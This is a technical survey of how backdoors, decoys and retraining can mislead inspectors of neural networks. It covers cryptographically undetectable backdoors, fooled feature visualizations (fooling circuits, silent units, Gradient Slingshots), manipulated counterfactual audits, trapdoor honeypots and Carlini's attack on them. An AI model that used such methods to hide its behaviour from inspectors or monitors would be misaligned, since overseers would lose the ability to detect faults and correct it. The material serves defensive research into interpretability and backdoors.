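The loss, p² − p + 0.5, is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and it reaches 1.25 at p = 1.5. Predictions between 0.5 and 1.5 therefore produce every loss from 0.25 to 1.25. If the pattern has a loss of 0.29 at some point, the remaining layers need to output 0.7 there, since 0.49 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.29.

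This is enough to build a decoy. For example, a function p(h) of a single coordinate h could have minima of 0.7 at h = 0.2 and 0.5 at h = 0.8, with a peak of 1 between them at h = 0.5, and rise towards both ends. The loss then has a shallow valley of 0.29 at h = 0.2 and a deeper one of 0.25 at h = 0.8, separated by a ridge of 0.5. Gradient descent on h alone settles in the shallow valley if it starts to the left of the ridge and takes small steps.

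The proof also explains what Skorokhodov and Burtsev saw. The input has no effect on the slice, so the pattern depends on the data only through how common each label is. The same pattern therefore appears on a test set, and even when handwritten digits are replaced with clothing, if both datasets have ten equally common labels. Finding a pattern is no harder than ordinary training, because it means fitting the later layers to a known function.

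A network whose output never depends on its input is useless, so Theorem 2 reserves only a few first-layer units for the coordinates and lets the rest pass on information about the input. The later layers can then make the output wrong by a chosen amount on each example. Where the pattern has a loss of 0.09, the network can output 0.3 when the label is 0 and 1.3 when it is 1, an error of 0.3 either way. At the pattern's lowest point the network does its task properly, and with enough units its loss there can be arbitrarily close to the global minimum. A slice of almost any shape can therefore contain a capable network. The proof no longer guarantees that the pattern carries over to test data, although Czarnecki and colleagues think it reasonable to expect.

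They also warn that if developers reward a network for having a particular local shape of loss surface along a few directions, the network might "cheat" by meeting the requirement with weights that have nothing to do with how it processes inputs. An inspector who takes a reassuring plot of the loss along two directions as evidence about the network could be misled in the same way.

### Leaving the slice

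Neither theorem constrains the loss in directions outside the slice, and training moves in all of them. The decoy at h = 0.2 traps a search that varies only h. But the output layer usually has its own bias, which adds directly to p, and the slope of the loss with respect to that bias is 2p − 1. At p = 0.7 the slope is 0.4, so gradient descent on all the weights lowers the bias, p falls towards 0.5, and the network leaves the valley. Most networks have far more weights than first-layer units, and changing any of those weights could let the network escape in a similar way.

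This limits what the theorems imply for fine-tuning, which normally varies many weights. The theorems also don't show how likely ordinary training is to come near such a slice, because in both proofs and the experiment, someone picks the pattern and then fits weights to it.

### Landscapes over inputs

Universal approximation gives a stronger result in input space. The weights determine the score at every input, so a large enough network can match any continuous landscape over a bounded set of inputs, in all its dimensions at once. Examples include the earlier landscape with hills at 3 and 8 and the decoys that Bareeva and colleagues trained into image networks.

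The theorem is about heights, and slopes can behave differently. Adding 0.01 · sin(1000x) to the two-hill score changes the score by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10. The original slope at x = 2, where the inspector starts, is only 2. Two networks could therefore agree to within 0.01 on every input and still send a gradient search in opposite directions, so testing a network's outputs cannot establish that its gradients are informative.

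An inspector could remove this ripple's effect by averaging the score over nearby inputs. It is harder to say whether some landscape could make every computationally feasible search fail.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, answered this for the case of a dishonest trainer. In their definition, a backdoor comes with a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can change the network's answer by slightly altering the input. Their theorems concern efficient inspectors, meaning those that run in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

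Their black-box theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most of cryptography depends on such functions. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart, and no efficient inspector can tell the backdoored networks from the originals by querying them. Even an inspector who has all the weights cannot efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored network and the original differ.

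The theorem covers PGD with as many restarts as polynomial time allows, trigger search, attacker models, and methods not yet invented. The altered inputs lie close to ordinary ones, but no efficient search can find them without the key. This is the strongest form of masking, but it isn't steering, because the theorem doesn't show that the network leads the search to any particular decoy. The weights may still reveal that the network has a backdoor, even though they don't help anyone trigger it.

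The white-box theorem removes that clue for a narrow class of networks, those with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, where training sets only the output layer. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two points of an arbitrary lattice. The theorem also requires that the network's decisions not be too close to the borderline. Under these conditions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, even with all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, under a different assumption.

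Any efficient probe an inspector runs must therefore give each result almost equally often on honest and backdoored networks. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust networks, and a backdoor of this kind existed for it. Any efficient test that passed the robust networks would also pass backdoored ones in which every input had an adversarial example.

The white-box theorem still allows a search to find adversarial examples in a backdoored network. If a search can find ordinary adversarial examples in honest networks of this class, it can find them in the backdoored ones too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

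Their own theorem closes this gap for some deep networks. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a bounded range. Anyone with the key can then change any input into a different one that gives almost the same output. Without the key, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find pairs whose outputs are nearly as close. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can barely tell the backdoored networks from ones without a backdoor. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the inspector's best possible advantage over guessing shrinks roughly as √(m/n). For a hundredfold compression, this is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

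Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a theorem about the weight space of networks made of threshold units, which output either 0 or 1. Every such network has an equivalent, only a few times larger, in which the slope of any loss with respect to any weight is exactly zero, so fine-tuning by gradient descent never changes it. The theorem relies on redundancy, but Gao's proof against redundant copies does not apply to it because threshold units are not smooth. This protection is easy to detect, since an inspector who saw that every gradient was exactly zero would know that the gradients were useless.

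### When a defender can recognize a trigger

Recognizing a trigger when it arrives can be much easier than finding it in advance, which may be infeasible. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a game. An attacker chooses an original classifier f. A trigger input x* is then drawn at random, and the attacker produces a modified classifier f* that gives a different answer on x* but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to decide which. The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases impossible to tell apart.

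If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class of classifiers the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender almost always wins if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is far below one divided by the VC dimension. For a class with VC dimension 1,000, that means far fewer than one input in a thousand.

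Rarer backdoors are easier to recognize because of the defender's method. The defender trains several new classifiers, each on a small sample of the suspect classifier's answers. If the backdoor is rare, most samples contain none of the altered answers, so most of the new classifiers answer x* as f would. The defender rejects the input when the majority disagrees with the suspect classifier.

A defence can also run in polynomial time if some efficient algorithm can learn the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was scrambled. Networks of threshold units can compute anything these circuits can, so under the same assumptions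 no efficient defence works for every network.

Decision trees are an encouraging exception. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and it can single out a rare trigger only at the end of a long branch. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender can therefore check how many tests the tree applied. This defence uses how the classifier reached its answer and requires no learning. Christiano and colleagues expect defences of this type to do better against bad behaviour that came from training, because a defence that relearns the classifier might relearn the behaviour too.

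### The lattice results of 2026

The white-box theorem and the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues both depend on lattice problems being hard. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems far faster than earlier methods. Its running time is about n raised to a multiple of log n, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential.

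The algorithm applies to structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularities make cryptography more efficient. According to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), its advantage comes from that structure and appears only at sizes much larger than those in standard cryptographic systems. The 2022 theorem assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices, without such structure, are hard. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for their security. It also mentions recent non-quantum attacks that take slightly less than exponential time, but these too are on structured lattices.

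*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (Gupte, 2026) comes closer to undermining the assumption that matters here. Its algorithm solves a problem closely related to Learning With Errors, a central problem of lattice cryptography that does not require extra structure. But the algorithm needs more than polynomially many samples, and the known conversion from Learning With Errors supplies only polynomially many clean ones. Gupte therefore states that the algorithm gives no new attack on Learning With Errors. The main algorithm came out of a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol, so there will probably be many more attempts of this kind.

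The black-box theorem is less exposed. It needs only some one-way function to exist, so breaking one particular cryptosystem would not overturn it.

### Whether training could get there

In all of these backdoor theorems, a trainer who knows the key puts the backdoor into the network. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this matters by considering an attacker who wants a model to misbehave on inputs that satisfy a secret rule, but who can convey the rule only through the labels of training examples. If the training works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure to obtain a copy of the rule. So no efficient training procedure can install a rule through labels if the rule is too hard for efficient algorithms to learn.

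Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form, each with a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was a single position, but both stayed at chance when recovering the key meant solving a problem related to Learning With Errors.

The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because the trainer tampers with the weights or with the random numbers used in training. Ordinary training on examples involves no such tampering, so it probably can't produce the strongest form of masking, at least for a rule that somebody chose beforehand. It can produce weaker forms, because a rule can be easy to learn from examples and still be very hard to find without them. Kaneko's defender starts with examples of the trigger, whereas an inspector has to search for them.

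Hidden targets can also exist without a designer. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that honest networks satisfying their three restrictions already contain pairs of inputs with almost identical outputs, and that no efficient algorithm can find these pairs. Because nobody holds a key to them, neither people nor the network can use them.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated informally, meaning that people would struggle to work out how it computes its answers. Informal obfuscation might be enough in practice, because the loss landscape only has to mislead the search that the inspector actually runs.

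## Feature visualizations redirected by retraining the network

Inspectors use feature visualization in practice, and engineers have found several ways to make its results misleading. The images that the search passes through look nothing like photographs, so an engineer can change how a unit responds to them while barely changing its response to photographs.

### Added circuits and silent units

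Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did this by adding parts to trained image classifiers. Their first method, the fooling circuit, starts with a unit F that responds to feathers, for example, and a unit D that responds to donuts. An added classifier, E, takes the network's input and returns 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Three more units then compute

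B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F. Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives D = 2 and F = 40. E is 1, so B is 0, C is 40, and A is 40, the same as F. For a synthetic image E is 0, which makes B equal to D and C equal to 0, so A is the same as D. Gradient ascent on A is then really gradient ascent on D and produces a donut, although A responds to feathers in photographs.

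The team gave every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, a standard image classifier, a circuit like this, and each unit's visualization then showed another unit's feature. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E sorted 99.49% of test inputs correctly. When they replaced D with a filter containing the Mona Lisa, the visualization showed the Mona Lisa. They also proved that such a circuit exists for any search procedure, as long as the images the search passes through never overlap with natural ones. A better optimizer alone would therefore not protect an inspector.

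However, an inspector who read the architecture would notice the extra units. F's own visualization would also still show feathers.

The second method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that feature visualization usually drives a unit's activation far above the level any photograph produces. In ResNet-50, another standard classifier, Geirhos and colleagues added an extra term to a unit's output:

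Δy = max(0, s(x) + b)

Here s(x) is the response of an added filter and b is a negative number. If b is −10 and no photograph takes s above 10, the extra term is zero for every photograph. The paper calls such a unit silent. A synthetic image that takes s to 50 adds 40 to the output. The added filter combines the original filter with a strong new pattern at right angles to it. Because the added filter includes the original, a search that raises the original activation should also raise s. Once s passes 10, the new pattern can dominate the gradient and pull the search towards that pattern.

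With this method, the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer were nearly identical. Accuracy did not change, and the altered network made the same prediction as the original on each of 10,000 further photographs. Starting the visualization from a photograph instead of noise produced the same false picture, because the extra term depends on how strong the activation becomes, not on where the search began.

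Networks trained on adversarial examples are slightly harder to alter, because the gap between their natural and synthetic activations is smaller. In one such ResNet-50, some photographs activated a unit more strongly than its visualization did. The team had to set b so that a few photographs also activated the extra term, and accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.8%. An inspector could respond by stopping the search at a natural level of activation, but Geirhos and colleagues expect that an engineer who knew about this limit could adapt to it.

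### Retraining without new parts

Fine-tuning can produce similar effects without adding anything to the architecture. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) used it to attack a different way of interpreting a unit, listing the photographs in a dataset that activate it most. Inspectors often use this method alongside feature visualization, so it matters whether both can fail, even though this one is not a gradient search.

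The researchers fine-tuned AlexNet, an older image classifier, on a sum of two losses. One penalized departures from the original network's predictions. The other moved chosen photographs up or down the ranking for every channel in a layer (a channel is one filter applied across the whole image). In one experiment they moved 100 photographs of goldfish up. For many channels, some or all of the top ten photographs then showed goldfish, and the network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

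The synthetic visualizations of those channels hardly changed. One still suggested cats although most of the channel's top photographs showed goldfish, so an inspector who used both methods would have seen a contradiction. In another experiment, the team made the top photographs for units related to people more balanced between men and women, but the gender bias in the network's predictions stayed almost the same.

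*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) describes a method, ProxPulse, that changes both the top photographs and the synthetic images. It takes a decoy photograph and trains the network to raise the weakest activation within a small distance of it. This creates an area of high activation around the decoy instead of a single sharp peak. When applied to a layer of AlexNet, ProxPulse made nearly every channel in the layer produce much the same synthetic image and also changed the top photographs. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

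It is less clear whether the channels kept their old functions. The researchers ranked photographs by how strongly they excited each channel before and after fine-tuning, then measured how well the two rankings agreed (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The average was 0.75 in the fifth layer but −0.28 in the fourth. Channels in the fourth layer had probably changed what they responded to, so their new visualizations may have been partly accurate.

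ProxPulse raises the ground around a decoy, but nothing in its loss connects that ground to the place where the search begins.

### Gradient Slingshots

Bareeva and colleagues supplied the missing connection. Their method, Gradient Slingshots, shapes the whole route from the start of the search to the decoy.

Most feature visualization adjusts a list of numbers q, usually the strengths of the image's spatial frequencies, which the software then converts into pixels. Let f(q) be the activation of the feature under inspection, and let qₜ be the decoy image in these coordinates (t stands for target). The method defines three regions:

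- The slingshot zone is a ball around the average starting point. The starting noise usually has a mean of zero, so the engineer can centre this ball at zero.
- The landing zone is a ball around the decoy.
- The tunnel contains every straight line from a point in the slingshot zone to a point in the landing zone.

Ideally, the feature behaves as before everywhere outside the tunnel. Inside it, the gradient is

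∇f(q) = γ(qₜ − q)

where γ is a positive constant. This gradient always points straight at the decoy and shrinks as the search gets closer. The only surfaces with these slopes have the form

f(q) = C − (γ/2)‖qₜ − q‖²

where ‖qₜ − q‖ is the distance to the decoy and C is a constant. Each is a smooth dome with its top at the decoy.

The proof that the search reaches the decoy is short. With step size ε, each step of gradient ascent is

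qᵢ₊₁ = qᵢ + εγ(qₜ − qᵢ) = (1 − εγ)qᵢ + εγqₜ

If εγ is between 0 and 1, the new point is a weighted average of the old point and the decoy, so it lies on the line between them. A search that starts in the slingshot zone therefore never leaves the tunnel. Each step multiplies the distance to the decoy by 1 − εγ, so the distance shrinks towards zero.

Suppose εγ is 0.1 and the search starts at a distance of 10. The distance falls by a tenth each step, to 9, then 8.1, and so on. It is 10 × 0.9²², or about 1, after 22 steps and about 0.1 after 44. The activation levels off sooner because its shortfall from the top of the dome is proportional to the square of the distance. By step 22, the activation has made about 99% of its total gain.

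Restarting the search within the slingshot zone does not help, because the distance between two runs also shrinks by a tenth each step, so they end at the same picture. An inspector could easily take this agreement as evidence that the picture is correct.

The proof assumes plain gradient ascent, without the usual random shifts and rotations. It also assumes that the gradient inside the tunnel has exactly the right form, and a real network can only approximate this. The engineer therefore fine-tunes the network on a loss with two parts. The manipulation loss measures how far the gradients in the tunnel are from the ones the engineer wants:

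L_M(θ) = average of ‖∇f(q) − γ(qₜ − q)‖² over points q sampled from the tunnel

To minimize this, the optimizer has to compute how the gradient with respect to the image changes with the weights. That can be difficult in some architectures, so Bareeva and colleagues also offer a version that compares the height of f with that of the dome. This version takes much less computation, but they found it less effective in convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50. This may be because a surface can be close to the right height and still have the wrong slopes, as the two-hill landscape did with a small ripple added.

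The preservation loss compares the network with its original version on photographs x:

L_P(θ) = w · average of (f_new(x) − f_old(x))² + (1 − w) · average of ‖g_new(x) − g_old(x)‖²

Here g is the full list of activations in the layer that contains the feature. The first term gives extra weight to the feature because the manipulation is most likely to disturb it. The total loss is αL_P + (1 − α)L_M, where α sets the balance between preserving the network and changing the visualization.

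### Results on trained networks

The team measured success by using CLIP, a model that represents images as vectors, to compare each visualization with the decoy. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The baseline is 0.5 to 0.6, the range that visualizations from the unaltered networks already scored.

| Network | Feature | Decoy | Similarity to decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
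| ResNet-50 | Wolf spider | Dalmatian with a tennis ball | 0.53 → 0.69 | 76.13% → 75.13% |
| ViT-L/32 | Broccoli | Sea lions on rocks | 0.51 → 0.50 | 76.97% → 76.06% |
| CLIP weapon detector | Assault rifle | Gentoo penguin | 0.60 → 0.88 | 99.30% → 98.04% (weapons other than assault rifles) |

In ResNet-50, the altered visualization had the Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of the tennis ball, but not the layout of the original photograph. The feature still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. The visualization searches used random transformations, capped gradients and the Adam optimizer, so the method worked outside the conditions of the proof. When the researchers repeated the experiment on ten other output units, all ten visualizations moved towards the Dalmatian.

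The balance between the two losses, set by α, mattered a great deal. With α at 0.9, ResNet-50 kept its accuracy but the similarity stayed at 0.53. With α at 0.2, accuracy collapsed to 22% and the similarity reached only 0.60. Bareeva and colleagues suspect that such drastic changes create new peaks far from the decoy. They found the useful settings by trying many values, so success also depends on a search by the engineer.

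The result for ViT-L/32, a vision transformer, is weaker. The image similarity did not rise, but the visualizations matched a written description of the sea lions better than before. They resembled the decoy mainly in composition, with animal-like shapes on rocks against a blue background. These visualizations would still hide the broccoli, but the engineer had much less control over what replaced it.

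The team also tested ProxPulse in the same ResNet-50 setting. Its visualizations came no closer to the Dalmatian than 0.54, and accuracy fell to 69% or 59%, depending on the setting. This fits the idea that a decoy needs a route from the starting point. However, the team developed the competing method, and Nanfack and colleagues designed ProxPulse to change whole layers, so the comparison may understate what ProxPulse can do.

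The experiment closest to a real inspection used a weapon detector. Bareeva and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of CLIP to recognize weapons, but labelled every assault rifle in the training data as harmless. An inspector would discover this fault by visualizing the internal feature for assault rifles and seeing that it pushed the classifier towards "not a weapon". The researchers then fine-tuned the network so that the visualization showed a penguin instead. The detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless, and the feature still identified rifles as well as before. The fine-tuning took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

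Larger networks seem easier to manipulate without obvious damage. The team trained 16 image classifiers of different depths and widths, and changed the visualization of each one's cat unit to a fish. The narrowest networks lost between 30 and 51 percentage points of accuracy. Networks eight times as wide lost between 2 and 5, and reproduced the fish more closely. Wider networks have more filters in which to store the decoy. The low resolution of the images, which were only 32 pixels square, probably helped too. On full-sized photographs, even large networks reproduced the decoy's features more than its exact appearance.

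### Checking against photographs

The preservation loss protects the feature's response to photographs, so an inspector can look at the photographs that activate it most. Bareeva and colleagues tested this by comparing the top 100 photographs before and after the manipulation. They divided the number of photographs that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in at least one. The result was 0.84 for the assault rifle feature, meaning the lists shared about 91 photographs, and 0.56 for the wolf spider unit, meaning they shared about 72.

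No penguin appeared among the top 100 photographs for the rifle feature. One Dalmatian appeared among those for the wolf spider unit, but it ranked first, so an inspector who looked only at the strongest photograph would have seen the decoy again. In some of the other networks, the top nine photographs changed substantially, but the researchers report that looking further down the list often recovered the original concept.

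An inspector would normally not have the original network for comparison, and could only notice that the photographs and the synthetic image show different things. That is weaker evidence, because many units in ordinary networks respond to several unrelated things. If the photographs show rifles and the visualization shows a penguin, the inspector might conclude that the unit responds to both. The inspector also needs photographs of the hidden concept, because a collection without rifles would not reveal a rifle feature.

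The check works best against an engineer who manipulated only the visualization, because one who expects the check can prepare for it. The goldfish experiment changed the top photographs, and ProxPulse changed both those and the synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their silent units could do something similar if the engineer lowered the threshold enough for the few photographs with the highest activations to pass it too.

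Pruning offers another way to detect the change. Nanfack and colleagues altered an AlexNet channel with ProxPulse, then removed all but the 30% of its incoming network that mattered most to it. The channel's visualization returned nearly to its original form, which suggests that the decoy depended on many minor connections. But they also used a method called CircuitBreaker to train networks in which the ranking of important connections was very different while the channel's behaviour stayed much the same. This suggests that pruning might also be unreliable against an engineer who knew that the inspector would use it.

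### Counterfactual explanations

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, misled a search that starts from real data instead of noise. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to a person's record that would reverse a decision about them, such as the extra income that would have got their loan approved. The search starts at the record x and adjusts a copy x′ to minimize

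G(x, x′) = λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the predicted probability of the good outcome, d is the distance between the records, and λ balances the two. An auditor can use the distance to look for discrimination. If women who were refused loans need much larger changes than men who were refused, the model may be unfair to women.

Slack and colleagues trained a model together with a small shift, δ. When the auditor's search started from the real records, it found changes of about the same size for both groups. When someone added δ to the records of the favoured group, the same search found much smaller changes. In one example, δ altered a man's age by half a year. The smaller change had been available from the beginning, but the model steered the search from the real record to a decoy, a more distant local minimum where the change was valid but needlessly large.

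Gradient Slingshots specifies the slopes along a route. Slack and colleagues instead trained the network on where the search ended. At the endpoint, the slope of G with respect to x′ is zero, and that is enough to calculate how the endpoint moves when a weight θ changes:

dx′/dθ = −(∂²G/∂x′²)⁻¹ · ∂²G/∂θ∂x′

For example, suppose G near the endpoint is (x′ − 3θ)². The second derivative in x′ is 2 and the mixed derivative is −6, so the endpoint moves by 3 for each unit of θ. The engineer needs to know what the search minimizes and be able to run it, but does not need to know how it takes its steps.

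The strongest result came from a model that predicted violent crime in US communities from 99 numerical features. Without the shift, the average distance was 35.7 for communities with a mostly Black population and 35.3 for the others. The shift cut the average for the other communities 20-fold, to 1.8. The model was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one. With three other search methods, the distance fell by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. On credit data with only seven numerical features, it fell about twofold for all four methods. Slack and colleagues think the extra features in the crime data made the manipulation easier.

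Adding random noise to each record before starting the search was the most effective remedy. It limited the manipulation to a 1.2-fold reduction, and the model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Starting from completely random points was less effective, leaving a 4.3-fold reduction. Searching over fewer features also helped, with little effect on accuracy. Smaller models were also harder to manipulate, but a model with a quarter of the parameters was only about 72% accurate.

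All of these attacks assume the engineer knows which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic, since regulators often publish their tests.

### What the engineers supplied

Gradient Slingshots depends on a decoy, knowledge of where the search starts, and a loss written to redirect the search, all of which a person provided. A defender can use similar means to plant a weakness that attracts attackers. The experiments give some indication of how much each of the three matters, but they don't settle whether a network could obtain them without an engineer.

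Steering a visualization toward a particular picture requires choosing a decoy, but hiding a feature does not. In one of their 2023 experiments, Nanfack and colleagues only pushed the top ten photographs for each channel down the ranking and let others take their place, which was enough to remove the original interpretation. Bareeva and colleagues tried many pictures as decoys for a unit that responds to gondolas, and ordinary photographs worked better than a plain colour or a sketch. The best was a bird on water with an outline like a gondola's. Decoys therefore seem easier to build from pictures that already activate the unit.

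Some methods depend more than others on knowing where the search starts. The proof for Gradient Slingshots covers only searches that begin in the slingshot zone, and adding noise to the starting point greatly weakened the manipulation of counterfactual explanations. Silent units require less information because they depend only on the search producing unusually high activations, which feature visualization is designed to do.

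The manipulation loss looks hardest to replace, because ordinary training on photographs uses no inputs from the tunnel and doesn't reward any particular gradient there. Even with this loss, ResNet-50's visualization did not move towards the decoy when α was 0.9.

Natural and synthetic images already affect an unaltered network differently, so the engineers did not have to create this difference. Geirhos and colleagues compared the effects of the two in Inception-V1. In the first two thirds of its layers, the activations from a visualization of a class were no more similar to those from photographs of that class than activations from photographs of different classes were to each other. The similarity rose only in the later layers. Two other collections of photographs, one with no classes in common with the training data, did not show such a large difference, so unfamiliarity alone does not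 explain it. Training had therefore left a region of input space where the network behaves very differently than it does on photographs, and where an engineer could add a decoy with little loss of accuracy.

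## Decoys for adversarial search and automated red-teaming

Defenders can plant decoys too, to catch attackers. Someone who runs PGD against an image classifier normally finds one of the many small alterations that fool it. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, gave classifiers an extra weakness, called a trapdoor, that an attacker's search would find before the natural ones. The classifier's owner knows which internal activations the trapdoor produces, so they can recognize an attack that uses it.

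### How a trapdoor works

A trapdoor is a pattern Δ that makes the classifier give a chosen label, t, to almost any image containing it. Shan and colleagues trained it in with the same method that attackers use for backdoors. They added the pattern to randomly chosen training images, labelled these copies t, and trained the network on the copies and the originals together:

minimize L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, x + Δ, t)

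The first term preserves ordinary accuracy, the second trains the trapdoor, and λ sets their relative weight. To protect a single label, the team used a 6-by-6 square of random noise in the bottom right corner, blended in at a tenth of full strength. To protect every label, they gave each label five small squares of its own, scattered across the image.

The second term should also make a search end at the trapdoor. An attacker who wants the label t changes the image to lower L(θ, x, t), and training has already made that loss very low at x + Δ. Training does not lower the loss in this way at natural weaknesses, which also tend to differ from one image to the next, while the trapdoor works from nearly every starting image. Shan and colleagues draw the trapdoor as a large new local minimum in the attacker's loss, but the drawing is a hypothesis, not a measurement.

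To detect attacks, the owner runs many trapdoored images through the network and averages their activations in the layer just before the output to get the trapdoor's signature. The owner then rejects any new image whose activations point in nearly the same direction as the signature. The similarity threshold depends on how many ordinary images the owner is willing to reject by mistake, which was 5% in the main tests. Comparing activations works better than looking for the pattern itself. PGD could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, while the trapdoor could change one by about 25, so PGD could not have copied the pattern exactly.

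The team tested six attacks, including FGSM and PGD. CW (Carlini and Wagner) minimizes both the loss and the size of the alteration, and Elastic Net is a variant of CW that measures size in two ways. BPDA replaces any part of the network that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth approximation. SPSA estimates slopes from small random steps instead of computing gradients. The table gives the share of attacks detected when every label had a trapdoor, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy before and after adding the trapdoors.

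| Task | CW | Elastic Net | PGD | BPDA | SPSA | FGSM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.1% | 99.2% → 98.6% |
| Traffic signs | 95.6% | 96.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 97.3% → 96.3% |
| Small photographs | 94.0% | 94.0% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 97.3% | 87.3% → 86.9% |
| Faces | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 97.5% | 96.3% | 94.8% | 99.4% → 98.8% |

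The face classifier contained 1,283 trapdoors, one for each person, but lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. In classifiers without trapdoors, attacked images matched the signature no better than ordinary images did, so the trapdoors caused the match. SPSA never computes a gradient, so its results show that the trapdoors changed the loss values as well as the gradients.

Removing the trapdoors first did not help an attacker much. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a label with an unusually small trigger, found no trapdoors because every label had one. Shan and colleagues also considered attackers who knew the exact pattern and trained the trapdoor out of a copy of the network. Searches on the cleaned copy avoided the trapdoor, but the adversarial examples they found fooled the protected network at most 6.7% of the time. Examples from the network before it had a trapdoor did so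 at most 3% of the time. The team had not expected this result, which suggests that training in the trapdoors also moved the natural weaknesses, so an inspector would have to search the altered network itself.

### What the formal analysis assumes

Shan and colleagues support the method with two theorems. Both assume that adding Δ to one of the owner's images produces the label t with probability at least 1 − μ. Under the first theorem, any attack whose activations closely match those of the trapdoored image produces t with at least the same probability. The second covers attackers whose images come from a different distribution than the owner's. The guarantee then falls by ρ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the trapdoor works on 97% of the owner's images and ρ is 0.05, an attack that matches the trapdoor produces t at least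 92% of the time.

Both theorems show that attacks matching the trapdoor succeed. The defence depends on the converse, that attacks which succeed will match the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this, and their proofs assume that the gradient towards the trapdoor dominates once the trapdoor is in place. Their evidence for the converse comes from experiments in which the six attacks followed the trapdoors at least 94% of the time. This leaves open whether a different search could succeed elsewhere.

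### Carlini's partial break

In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) found such a search in two and a half hours. He measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The defence had scored at least 0.97 against existing attacks.

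Carlini's first attack changed the image by δ to maximize

L(θ, x + δ, y) − 8 · s(x + δ)

where y is the correct label and s is the similarity to the trapdoor's signature. This lowered the AUC to 0.46. The weight of 8 took some tuning, since 5 was too small and 10 too large. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

His second attack did not need this balance. While the classifier was still right, each step raised the loss, and once the classifier was wrong, each step lowered the similarity. These two kinds of step often undid each other's progress, so Carlini removed from each loss-raising step the part that would also change the similarity. For example, if the gradient of the loss is (1, 2) and the gradient of the similarity is (0, 1), the step follows (1, 0). A small step in that direction raises the loss without changing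 the similarity. The AUC fell to 0.02, which means the detector almost always rated the attacked image *less* suspicious than the ordinary one. At a threshold that rejected 10% of ordinary images, it caught none of the attacks. Carlini kept the alterations within the original size limit.

A decoy that catches almost every search is easy to locate, even for an attacker who does not know its signature in advance. Carlini pointed out that the attacker can run an ordinary attack on many images and average the activations of the results. Nearly all of these attacks end at the trapdoor, so the average is close to the signature, and the attacker can then avoid it.

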